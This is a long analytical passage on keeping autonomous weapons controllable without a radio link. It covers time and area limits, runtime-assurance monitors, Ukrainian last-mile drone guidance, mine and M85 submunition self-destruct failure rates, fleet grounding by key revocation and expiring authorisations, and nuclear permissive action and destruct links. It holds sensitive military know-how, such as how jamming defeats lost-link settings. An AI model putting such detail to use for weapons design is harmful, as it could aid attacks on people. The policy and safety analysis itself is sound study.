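Limits that a crew sets before launch still work when the link fails, because the machine only has to compare its clock, its position or a counter with a stored value.

A time limit is the simplest way for a robot to stop without an operator's command. A munition might carry fuel for several hours but be allowed to attack for only twenty minutes, after which it goes to a safe area or destroys itself. Because the clock is onboard, radio jamming cannot stop it. The designer still has to decide what happens if time runs out during a dive, when turning away may put other people at risk.

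An area limit, or *geofence*, is harder to enforce because the machine has to work out where it is. Without satellite navigation its estimate drifts, and an enemy who broadcasts false navigation signals can shift the calculated position and so, in effect, move the fence. An aircraft also cannot turn on the spot. To stay inside the boundary, it has to start turning some distance before reaching it:

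*margin = position error + speed × reaction time + turning radius*

A munition flying at 50 m/s and banked at 45 degrees turns with a radius of about 255 m. Adding 100 m for possible position error and 50 m for a one-second reaction time gives a margin of roughly 400 m. If the crew has permission to search a square with 2 km sides, the munition must begin its turns at the edge of an inner square with 1.2 km sides, which has about a third of the area. To cover the whole square, the crew must accept that the munition will sometimes stray outside it.

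A limit on the number of engagements caps how often a machine can repeat a mistake. A munition with one warhead has this limit built in. The limit matters more for an armed vehicle or an air-defence gun, where one wrong classification could lead to a series of attacks on similar objects. If the machine needs fresh authorisation after each engagement, the operator has a chance to notice an error before the machine repeats it. But a limit could be disastrous against a salvo of missiles, because a battery that must stop for authorisation after four engagements may let the fifth missile through.

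Governments disagree about whether to name this limit. By the GGE's session of August and September 2026, the chair had removed the number of engagements from a draft list of control measures. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but argued that requiring reauthorisation after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. China also objected to naming scale, duration and area, and preferred to keep only the types of targets. Norway has the better argument about usefulness, because a programmer can write a counter from "three engagements" but not from "scale". The salvo example suggests that the number has to depend on the weapon, and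 the ICRC pointed out that the draft measures set no thresholds.

All these limits cap the harm but do not prevent it. A munition limited to twenty minutes, four square kilometres and one warhead can still hit the wrong vehicle.

### Runtime assurance

An onboard system has to enforce the limits, preferably one separate from the software that flies the aircraft and selects targets. *Runtime assurance* does this with a simple, well-tested monitor that checks a complex controller and takes over when the controller is about to break a safety rule.

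The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. Sha summed it up in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a safe controller with modest abilities, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the monitor and the safe controller on a separate chip to protect against malware in the high-performance controller. This is the same principle as the independent termination systems on test ranges, except that no person has to send the command.

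American F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Hobbs and her colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had sent the right order in time, but the only person who could carry it out was unconscious.

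The monitor has to act before the rule is broken. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that merely satisfy the rule from states in which the backup controller can go on satisfying it. For a vehicle approaching a boundary, the second condition is:

*speed² ≤ 2 × braking rate × distance to the boundary*

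A vehicle moving at 4 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop, so the monitor must take over while at least that distance remains, plus an allowance for its own delay. In more complicated cases, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the machine's present position and step in when the simulation only just ends safely. Either way, the guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the machine and no longer holds if the real machine behaves very differently, as one with a damaged wing or worn brakes might.

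ASTM (2021) applies the idea to unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269, first published in 2017. If the monitor detects that the complex function is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft into an unsafe state, it disengages that function and starts a recovery function. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, several of whom helped write the revised edition, explain the thinking behind it in *ASTM F3269*. Every condition in which the complex function may operate needs a monitor that can detect when that function goes wrong and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid the aircraft to operate in that condition.

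The monitor can check the aircraft's behaviour without inspecting the complex software. Nagarajan and colleagues list duration, area, altitude and speed among the things it can bound. In a German study of cargo drones, a monitor ends the flight if the aircraft crosses its geofence, to keep it away from populated areas. An armed force could enforce a weapon's time and area limits in much the same way, although F3269 addresses flight safety, not attacks.

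A monitor's usefulness depends on the action it can trigger. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), writing for NASA, require that action to meet the same level of assurance as the monitored function, and the monitor to meet a higher level than the system it monitors. Needless interventions are also a problem. Under the 2017 edition of F3269, in the copy at Standards.ie, manufacturers should minimise false triggers, and repeated interventions in one mission may be a sign that the complex function is faulty. For a weapon, that suggests disabling it until someone has inspected it, instead of returning control to the complex function each time.

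### What a monitor cannot recognise

Simple monitors work because speed, height and distance are easy to measure and the rules about them are short. But no short formula can test whether an attack follows the rules that matter most, which require distinguishing a soldier from a farmer with a shovel, recognizing when someone is trying to surrender, and weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage.

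Research on self-driving cars shows the limits of a simple onboard monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a monitor uses a laser scanner to check whether the car's machine-learning software has missed an obstacle. The monitor detects obstacles without identifying them, and its only response is to bring the car to a full stop. It is guaranteed to detect an object at distance *x* only if the object's height is at least *kx + b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the algorithm.

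With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 m for *b*, the monitor would be certain to detect a standing adult 1.7 m tall at up to 150 m, but a wounded person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, only at up to 10 m. To be sure of stopping within 10 m, a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² would have to stay below 36 km/h, even before allowing for any delay. The guarantee is still useful because it holds even if the machine-learning software fails completely. But the monitor would treat a civilian, a soldier and a fallen tree alike, so although it is good enough for deciding whether to brake, it can't help decide whether to shoot.

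One remedy is to let the monitor use the machine-learning software's own conclusions. Safety standards normally forbid this, because an error in the software could then cause an error in the monitor, but Bansal and colleagues work out conditions under which it is acceptable. For example, their monitor may use the lane markings detected by the software when checking for obstacles, because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. A weapon's monitor therefore could not safely check the target classifier using the classifier's own output. It would need a second, independent way of identifying targets, which would probably be as complex and as hard to verify as the first.

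Finland made a bolder claim for onboard systems at the GGE in 2026. It accepted that every weapon has a point of no return for its operator, but said that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack at any point of the authorised operation. This is partly right. In the wave-off example, a human operator needed seven seconds to abort in response to a new event, while the munition needed only 1.5 seconds to turn away. A monitor that reacted almost at once could therefore abort as late as 75 m from the target, instead of 350 m. But it could not abort in the last 1.5 seconds, and it would turn the munition away only for a reason that its designers had built it to detect.

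### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given developers a strong incentive to build weapons that keep going without a link. Both sides rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. Kateryna Bondar's report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 m of valuable equipment, which is where the pilot has to aim. The commander of Ukraine's unmanned forces says that Ukraine's own jamming also frequently interferes with its drones.

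The usual response is *last-mile navigation*. The pilot finds and confirms a target and locks the drone on to it from outside the jammed zone, then software steers the drone the rest of the way. A module from one Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. Another widely used system, VGI-9, also has a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area. After lock-on, VGI-9 needs no further input, though the pilot can still adjust the course slightly if the link works.

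Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. These figures are estimates that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on, and some of those interviewees sell the systems. The figures count a drone as a hit if it lands within a reasonable distance of the aim point. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software. For them, the improvement is closer to a doubling than to the three- or fourfold increase that CSIS gives, though that is still a very large gain for a part that costs less than the drone.

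In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about half a per cent of the nearly two million that the country built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted such drones to make up at least half of its purchases in 2025, or about a million drones. The estimate does not show how many it received. A press feature reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes drones with autonomous features in daily combat use during 2025, and cites a manufacturer's claim that one model, the Bumblebee, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring. The technology has also spread to larger aircraft. The Strategist, an Australian security publication, reports that drones striking Russian supply lines at depths beyond 100 km have autonomous guidance for the final approach, which makes them harder to stop by jamming.

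Most of these systems automate the steering, but a pilot still chooses the target and decides whether to attack. ZIR, another Ukrainian company in Bondar's report, sells software that detects targets by itself. It is working towards drones that search a specified zone and attack what they find there without any communication. After launch, the only controls on such a drone would be the edge of the zone and the time limit.

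### Whether to stop or continue

An enemy can use a jammer to stop a machine that is set to stop when it loses its link, but if the machine is set to continue, its own operator can no longer stop it. Better radios make this problem rarer but do not remove it.

The case for continuing an attack after the link is lost is strongest when an operator has already approved a specific target. The machine is then carrying out a human decision, and breaking off could drop a live warhead somewhere nobody chose. If an army's munitions all turn away when jammed, the enemy can also protect every tank with a cheap jammer. But the operator approved the attack based on what the camera showed at the time. A bus may since have pulled up beside the tank, or the tracking software may switch from the tank to an ambulance behind it, and nobody can intervene without a link.

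Being unable to call off an attack matters more the longer the machine is out of reach. Suppose that events which should cancel an attack occur at random, on average once an hour, a rate invented for illustration. An FPV drone flying at 28 m/s crosses the last 300 m in about 11 seconds, and the chance of such an event in that time is 0.3 per cent. The chance is 15 per cent for a munition that searches for ten minutes without a link, and 63 per cent for one that searches for an hour. The risk rises with time at any constant rate, so someone could reasonably accept the final seconds of a locked attack but reject an hour of unsupervised searching.

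The heartbeat limit can determine whether a jammed drone completes its attack, even if nobody has debated that choice. With a limit of five misses, the drone in this example would break off about 160 m from the target. With a limit of fifteen, it would strike before reaching the limit, so its lost-link setting would never take effect. An engineer who raised the limit that far to avoid false stops would also be deciding to let jammed drones complete their attacks.

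The US directive forbids semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets while communications are down, but lets them continue against targets that an operator has already chosen. China told the GGE that some small systems instead deactivate automatically when disconnected. Stopping is less of a problem for an armed ground vehicle than for a munition, because the vehicle can lock its weapon, wait where it is and resume when the link returns, if the enemy has not reached it by then.

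## What mines and submunitions show about self-destruction and self-deactivation

Most mines have no radio link, so nobody can call one back after it is laid, and it may stay active long after the enemy has left. Since 1907, treaties have required some mines to become harmless by themselves, so mines provide the longest legal record of stopping a weapon without an operator. The best field evidence on how well such mechanisms work comes from *submunitions*, small bombs that a larger shell, rocket or bomb releases over an area.

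### The one-hour rule of 1907

Hague Convention VIII restricts naval mines that explode when a ship touches them. Its first article, in the copy kept by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, sets three rules:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
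- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its target.

The one-hour limit for unanchored mines starts when human control ends, much as a heartbeat timer starts from the last valid message. A mine that cannot detect when control ends can still comply by starting a one-hour timer when it enters the water. The rule for anchored mines resembles a geofence, because the weapon must become safe when it leaves its assigned place.

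The convention is much vaguer about anchored mines that stay moored. States promised only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless "within a limited time". States that did not yet own suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention binds no state in a war unless every state fighting has joined it. It also permits no failures, and without an acceptable failure rate, designers have no reliability target to build or test against.

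### Percentages and deadlines for landmines

The CCW's rules on landmines do set such targets. Article 6 of the United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) covers *remotely delivered* mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. If they are anti-personnel mines, they must meet two limits in the protocol's Technical Annex:

- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
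- Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate. Up to 1,000 may still be there after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. The back-up may therefore fail in only 10 of the 1,000 cases left to it, or 1 per cent. If the first mechanism works better than the protocol requires, the back-up can be worse:

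| Mines that fail to self-destruct | Left for the back-up, out of 10,000 | Back-up failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 5% | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% |

The back-up's failure rate has to hold among the mines whose first mechanism has failed, which are not a random sample. If a manufacturing fault disables both mechanisms in 0.5% of the mines, 50 of the 10,000 will stay live, five times the limit, even if the back-up works in all the others.

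A draining battery makes a good back-up because it tends to fail safely. If the battery dies early, an electronic self-destruct mechanism may not fire, but a fuze that needs the same battery cannot fire either. The mine still contains explosive, and a clearance team that finds 1,000 unexploded mines after 120 days cannot easily tell which 10 are live. For this reason the protocol also forbids fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it, if that device can still work after the mine has deactivated.

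An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand or from nearby may rely on people instead of self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms if it fences and marks the area, has soldiers monitor it, and clears the mines before leaving. It does not have this option for remotely delivered mines, presumably because it cannot fence an area that the enemy holds.

States could also postpone compliance for mines they had already produced, for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. According to the United Nations' status page for *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, it took effect in December 1998, so the last postponements ended in December 2007. Many of the protocol's 106 parties have since given up anti-personnel mines altogether under a separate 1997 treaty, so the percentages matter most for states outside that treaty.

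### The weaker rule for other mines

Article 6(3) covers remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines, chiefly anti-vehicle mines. "To the extent feasible", these must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up that deactivates the mine when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was placed.

The article sets no failure rate and no number of days. An army that wants to block a road for two days and one that wants to block it for a year could both claim to comply, since each decides how long its purpose lasts. The word "feasible" gives states more discretion, because elsewhere the protocol defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. A state could therefore argue that a back-up was not feasible because it was too expensive or made the mine less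 effective.

The wording of Article 6(3) does have one advantage over a fixed deadline, in that it at least calls for the designer to consider when the mine's military purpose will end. If that purpose ends after six hours, a mine that stays live for 30 days is a danger with no benefit to anyone. The United States has proposed reusing the article's wording for autonomous weapons.

### The M85 and its self-destruct mechanism

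The best evidence of how well the mechanisms work in a war concerns the M85, an Israeli submunition that is the size of a small drinks can and weighs about 300 grams. Israel Military Industries designed it to leave fewer *duds* (submunitions that fail to explode and remain on the ground) than older American types.

Estimates for those older types varied widely. Human Rights Watch (2006) listed official failure rates for one of them, the M77, of 5 per cent in one Pentagon report, 16 per cent in another and up to 23 per cent from the US General Accounting Office. For the M85, manufacturers and several governments claimed less than 1 per cent. In 2007, during negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty, some states used such figures to argue that the treaty should allow submunitions with self-destruct mechanisms.

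King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared those claims with duds on the ground in Lebanon. They explain the submunition's working sequence:

1. An artillery shell opens 400 to 600 m above the ground and pushes out 49 spinning M85s.
2. A ribbon on each one unfurls and, by its drag, unscrews a striker that had been holding a slide in place.
3. The spin moves the slide across until the detonator lies under the striker. The submunition is now armed.
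4. The same movement lights a slow-burning delay.
5. When the submunition hits the ground, the striker hits the detonator. If that does not set off the explosive, the delay should fire the detonator 15 seconds after arming, usually 5 to 7 seconds after impact.

The self-destruct mechanism is therefore less of a back-up than it appears. If the ribbon tears off or the slide jams, the submunition never arms and the self-destruct delay never starts. If the detonator is faulty, neither the main firing mechanism nor the self-destruct mechanism can set off the submunition. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either mechanism is ready to work.

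Norway tested its own stock in 2006 by firing 192 shells at a flat gravel range. Sensors recorded every explosion and showed which ones the self-destruct mechanism had caused.

| Result | Submunitions |
|---|---|
| Exploded without needing self-destruction | 9,278 |
| Exploded through self-destruction | 26 |
| Armed, but both mechanisms failed | 9 |
| Never armed | 95 |
| Total | 9,408 |

The last two groups total 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11 per cent. Without self-destruction, there would have been 130 duds, or 1.38 per cent. The mechanism worked in 26 of the 35 cases where it could have, about 74 per cent, but it removed only a fifth of the duds because most had never armed. An equally reliable mechanism that worked independently of arming and of the detonator would have left about 33 duds, or 0.36 per cent.

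Thirty-five cases are too few to measure the mechanism's reliability accurately, although earlier Norwegian tests had also put it at 70 to 80 per cent. The number is small partly because the test range was hard gravel, which sets off nearly every armed submunition on impact. In mud, snow or thick vegetation, many more would fail to explode on impact and depend on the self-destruct mechanism.

### Counting duds in Lebanon

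Israel fired M85 submunitions into southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. To calculate a failure rate, King and colleagues needed the number of duds and the number of submunitions fired. Israel had not released its firing data, so they worked out the number fired from debris. Each shell held 49 submunitions and left behind an empty casing, a crater where the casing landed, a base and a metal plate.

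They identified 19 places where Israel had used the M85 and studied six in detail. A mine-clearance team from the humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid searched four of the six, both on the surface and with detectors to a depth of 20 cm. The team photographed each dud and recorded its position and condition, partly because Israel had also fired a nearly identical submunition that had no self-destruct mechanism.

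At one site near the village of Aytarun, the team confirmed 19 duds and found signs of at most four shells, so at least 19 of at most 196 submunitions had failed. Two other sites also had enough debris for a firm estimate. The failure rates at the three sites were at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent.

These figures exclude shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. At the third site, three such shells left another 43 duds, and counting them would have raised the dud rate there to 25 per cent. Excluding them is fair when judging the submunition, but all 49 duds are a danger to people who use the land.

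Where a team has searched the whole site, debris is a reasonable substitute for Israel's firing data, although some object that nobody can calculate a failure rate without that data. Evidence from some sites rules out a low rate even without a count of shells. At one of them, about 20 duds lay within a 50 m by 50 m square. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, Israel would have had to fire about 40 shells at that spot to leave that many, and the site showed no sign of this.

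A more serious problem is that clearance teams learned of a site only if someone had found duds there, which King and colleagues acknowledge skews the sample. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds (0.99⁴⁹), and nobody would report them. The rest would leave about 1.3 duds each, so a survey of those alone would find a failure rate of 2.6 per cent. The three Lebanese sites had 42 duds from at most eight shells, or more than five per shell. This kind of selection could therefore exaggerate a low rate, but not to 10 per cent.

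The rate may well have differed between places. The Mines Advisory Group, another clearance organisation, estimated 1.5 to 3 per cent at a site in Kfar Seer, though it expected a fuller search to find more duds. The Israeli submunitions were also about 16 years old, while those in the Norwegian test were eight or nine, and Israel probably fired them with strong propellant charges. In the Norwegian test, a stronger charge made the submunitions spin faster, which damaged more of them and raised the failure rate from 0.92 to 1.47 per cent. Switzerland said it had modified its own version, but King and colleagues reply that small design changes would not prevent most causes of failure.

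Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was promoting a treaty, and Norwegian People's Aid still campaigns against cluster munitions. But one of the three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and the Norwegian army stockpiled the same submunition. The evidence for a rate of about 10 per cent is strong at the three sites but weaker as an average for Lebanon, which King and colleagues did not set out to measure. A rate below 1 per cent is very hard to reconcile with their findings.

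### What counts as harmless

The manufacturer also claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which counts only armed duds. By that measure, the rate in the Norwegian test, which left 9 armed duds, was about 0.1 per cent instead of 1.11 per cent. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had armed, so the rate there would be about 5 per cent even by the manufacturer's measure.

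King and colleagues reject the distinction because an unarmed dud can arm later. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds from the test range into cement mixers, one at a time, to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 18 did. The protocol's percentages for landmines have a similar gap, because they cover only activated mines.

A low failure rate can also leave a large number of duds. The UN's mine action centre in southern Lebanon estimated that Israel fired around four million submunitions of all types. Even a failure rate of 1 per cent would have left about 40,000 duds.

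### The conditions in the cluster munitions treaty

States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, a few months after the M85 study came out. They did not exempt submunitions simply for having a self-destruct mechanism, and they set no maximum failure rate. Under Article 2(2)(c), in the text of the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2011), a munition with explosive submunitions escapes the ban only if it meets all five of these conditions:

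- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 meets none of these criteria. A shell contains 49 submunitions, each weighing about 300 grams. They do not detect targets, and their self-destruct mechanism uses a burning chemical delay instead of electronics. A US Army fuze specialist told a meeting of experts in 2007 that such delays are notoriously sensitive to age and storage conditions. With an electronic fuze, the designer can also use a draining battery as a back-up to self-destruction.

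The limit on the number of submunitions in each shell probably protects civilians at least as much as the electronics do. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, a shell with nine submunitions would leave fewer than one dud on average, compared with about five for a shell of M85s.

All five conditions describe the munition's design, so an expert can check them by examining it. But a poor electronic mechanism satisfies the treaty as well as a good one. King and colleagues point out that advanced submunitions of this kind cost too much to fire in the numbers needed to prove a low failure rate. The exempted weapons also search for their own targets, which makes them more like autonomous weapons than the M85 is.

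The argument over self-destruct mechanisms has returned in Europe, where Lithuania has left the convention. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025) responds to claims that newer mechanisms have largely solved the problem. It accepts that new types exist, notably in Russia, but maintains that none on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It has no comparable field survey of the newer types, so its case rests on the M85 and on the design compromises that any very small munition requires.

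### From munitions to robots

The form of the landmine standard would suit robots well. It specifies a group of weapons, a deadline and the maximum share that may still be dangerous afterwards. A similar rule for loitering munitions might require that, of those that find no target, no more than one in 1,000 can still explode two hours after launch. That would give engineers a definite limit to meet, which "to the extent feasible" does not.

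The deadlines themselves cannot be carried over to robots, because robots move. At 50 m/s, a loitering munition covers 180 km in the hour that the Hague convention allows. The protocol also requires armies to record where they have scattered mines and when the mines will self-destruct, so that people can later avoid or clear the area. A record of where a loitering munition was launched gives little idea of where it came down after hours of searching, unless it transmitted its position before the link failed.

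The M85's shared detonator is a reason to extend the test ranges' rule on independent termination to back-ups. A time limit, a geofence and a self-destruct command can all fail together if they fire the same detonator. Battery exhaustion is also less final in a robot, because anyone who finds the robot may be able to recharge it. Irreversibly deactivating a warhead would require a fuze with its own battery that nobody can recharge or easily replace.

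A mine's self-destruct mechanism works only once, so a manufacturer can test only a sample and must trust that the rest are similar. Reusable robots have a clear advantage because a crew can order a vehicle to stop before each mission and then send out the same vehicle. Crews can't test a warhead's self-destruct charge this way. If crews always tested the stop command in a quiet yard with perfect reception, they would repeat the mistake of the gravel range. The Norwegian and Lebanese failure rates for the M85 differ by a factor of about nine. Nobody should apply that factor to robots, but it is a reason to distrust any failure rate measured in easy conditions.

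With large fleets, as with submunitions, even a low failure rate would leave many live weapons on the ground. If all of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine built in 2024 had carried live warheads, and one in 100 had missed its target and then failed to become safe, about 20,000 live warheads would have remained.

Software updates are the largest difference between robots and mines. A mine's mechanism changes only as it ages, and failures are mostly scattered across a stockpile. An update can change the stop function of every robot in a fleet overnight, so last month's test may no longer apply. An update can also make every robot fail to stop at the same time. In a fleet of 10,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of this gives an average of ten failures, the same as a fleet in which ten robots have a faulty stop function. But it could leave all 10,000 robots running at once.

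## Taking a whole fleet out of use, and who holds the power to do it

When an update or a design error affects every robot of a model, the armed force has to stop the ones on missions and keep all of them from setting out again until they are repaired. It has several ways to keep them out of use, and each misses different machines.

### Ways to withdraw a model

A *grounding order* tells every unit to stop using the model. It needs no special equipment in the robot, but it works only if each unit receives it and obeys. A unit under attack may decide that a faulty drone is better than none, and the order has no effect on drones that an enemy has captured.

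A *software update* can repair the fault or lock the machine. The robot must be switched on and connected, and it must check that the update comes from an authorised source. Careful engineers try an update on a few machines first because a bad one could do more harm than the original fault, but this takes time.

The force can also *revoke keys* by sending out a list of the digital keys that robots and control stations should no longer accept. This is fast and can single out one captured drone. But if neither the robot nor the controller has received the list, they will still accept each other.

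An *expiring authorisation* is a signed message that permits a robot to operate until a set date. Before takeoff or arming, the robot checks the signature and compares the date with its own clock. To ground the fleet, the force stops issuing new authorisations. This works like the heartbeat, but over days instead of seconds. The check should happen before the mission and confirm that enough time remains to complete the mission, so that no aircraft loses its permission in mid-air.

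*Physical collection* is the slowest method, but the only one that also removes the explosives. It works well for machines in depots if the records are accurate, but it doesn't work for captured machines.

### Revocation and expiry compared

Suppose an army has 2,000 drones and discovers that their targeting software sometimes mistakes ambulances for trucks. It can reach 1,800 of them. The other 200 are in storage without a connection, in enemy hands or out of contact.

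If the army revokes the keys of all 2,000 drones, 1,800 stop within hours, but the other 200 are disconnected and do not receive the revocation list. If none of them reconnects, all 200 could still fly with the fault over the following year, a total of 73,000 drone-days.

Suppose that each drone also needs an authorisation that lasts seven days, which the army renews daily while the drone is in contact. The 200 then stop within a week without receiving any message. Together they could operate for at most 1,400 drone-days, and probably far fewer, because any drone that lost contact more than a week ago has already stopped. Drones still in contact could fly for up to another week if the army relied on expiry alone, so it should revoke their keys and rely on expiry only for the rest.

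Expiry also grounds friendly units that are cut off in battle. If a unit has the same chance of regaining contact at every moment, and outages last three days on average (a figure invented for illustration), the share of cut-off units that lose their drones before contact returns is:

*share = e^(−length of authorisation / average outage)*

| Authorisation lasts | Longest a drone can work out of contact | Cut-off units that lose their drones |
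|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 72% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 10% |
| 14 days | 14 days | 1% |
| 30 days | 30 days | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

The enemy influences how long outages last, so longer authorisations may have greater drawbacks than the table suggests. An enemy who knows about the seven-day limit has a reason to jam a surrounded unit for eight days, and that unit probably needs its drones more than any other.

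An army can reduce this problem in several ways. An authorisation is a small file, so a courier could carry it on a memory card when the radio is jammed. A drone whose authorisation has expired could lose its ability to attack but keep its camera. Commanders could also have a reserve code that extends the authorisation for a few days, although an enemy who overran the unit might capture the code along with the drones.

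Expiry works only if the drone's clock keeps running in storage and a captor cannot easily set it back. It does not protect against a captor who replaces the drone's electronics. If the renewal service fails for a week and the army has no back-up, all 2,000 drones stop, including those with no fault.

### Permission codes on nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent for a weapon that needs a code is the *permissive action link*, an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, these locks are meant to keep warheads and bombs safe in transit and storage, and to stop anyone who gets hold of one from detonating it.

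The United States began fitting locks to its nuclear weapons overseas in the 1960s. Sherman Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that these locks separate possession of a weapon from permission to use it. An expiring authorisation does the same for a drone. When Frankel wrote, the thousands of nuclear weapons on US naval vessels still had no such locks and relied on human procedures. Retired submarine commanders told him they firmly opposed the locks. Part of their concern was probably that a submarine can be hard to reach by radio, which is also a problem for a drone unit that needs to renew its authorisation.

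The locks do not protect against a bad order from the top. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) explains that the American launch order contains the unlock codes and goes directly to the commanders of the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. He describes a system designed to enable use quickly rather than block it. Without such an order, the safeguards work against a launch. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, notes that the US Air Force requires safeguards in nuclear software that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

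### Frankel's proposal for destroying a missile after launch

A permissive action link cannot stop a missile that is already in the air. Frankel proposed adding a "destructive action link" that would let a government destroy its own missile after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Test missiles already carried equipment for this, but nuclear-armed ones did not, even though the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" a weapon involved in such an accident.

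His system would work in five steps:

1. Satellites, radar or sensors near the silo detect the launch.
2. They alert a control centre.
3. The people with authority to order a launch decide whether to abort this one.
4. The centre sends a destruct code to the missile through a satellite.
5. The government tells the threatened country the missile's time, position and trajectory, so that it can observe the destruction.

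Frankel calculated that a satellite in a distant orbit would need a transmitter of only about 12 watts, so the radio equipment was not an obstacle. The flight of an intercontinental missile would leave about 20 minutes to act.

Disarming the warhead by radio would have been simpler and cheaper, but the threatened country could not have seen it happen and might have retaliated. A conventional explosion would be visible on radar, but a dishonest government could stage one without destroying the warhead. Frankel therefore also considered a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, because its X-rays would prove that the warhead was gone. A state that grounds its drones through software has a milder version of this problem, since a locked drone looks the same as one ready to fly.

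The main objection was that an enemy might obtain the code and destroy missiles that the government had launched intentionally. Strategic Air Command controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, on the website of the technology company Amida, reports that the command's General Thomas Power believed a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge disable the weapons. The command refused to put destruct charges on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight.

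Frankel answered with several layers of protection:

- The code would be a random number instead of an encrypted command, so intercepting one code would reveal nothing about the next.
- The missile would accept only a few attempts. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so even 100 guesses would have a chance of about one in 43 million.
- Separate centres would each hold the codes for only some of the missiles. The government could also split a code into several parts, of which a set number would be enough to rebuild it.
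- Once the government had irrevocably decided to launch, it could send a "disable code" to switch off the destruct link. Nobody could switch it back on remotely.

He accepted that no principle could eliminate the risk of espionage, so he added the disable code. The code is a good solution for an all-out nuclear attack, because a government that has made an irrevocable decision no longer needs the destruct link. It would work poorly for drones, because an army needs to be able to withdraw faulty drones during a war, which is also when the enemy most wants to ground them.

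Frankel also considered whether a president who could abort missiles in flight might launch some as a threat. He thought Cold War history made this unrealistic. The temptation seems stronger with loitering munitions, since launching them before anyone has found a target is part of their normal use. A commander who trusts the recall may launch more of them, and each launch then depends on the recall working.

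### Whether the United States can disable exported F-35s

When a state buys weapons abroad, the supplier and its government may also be able to take them out of use. Buyers of advanced drones could come to depend on a supplier as buyers of the F-35, a piloted American fighter jet, already do.

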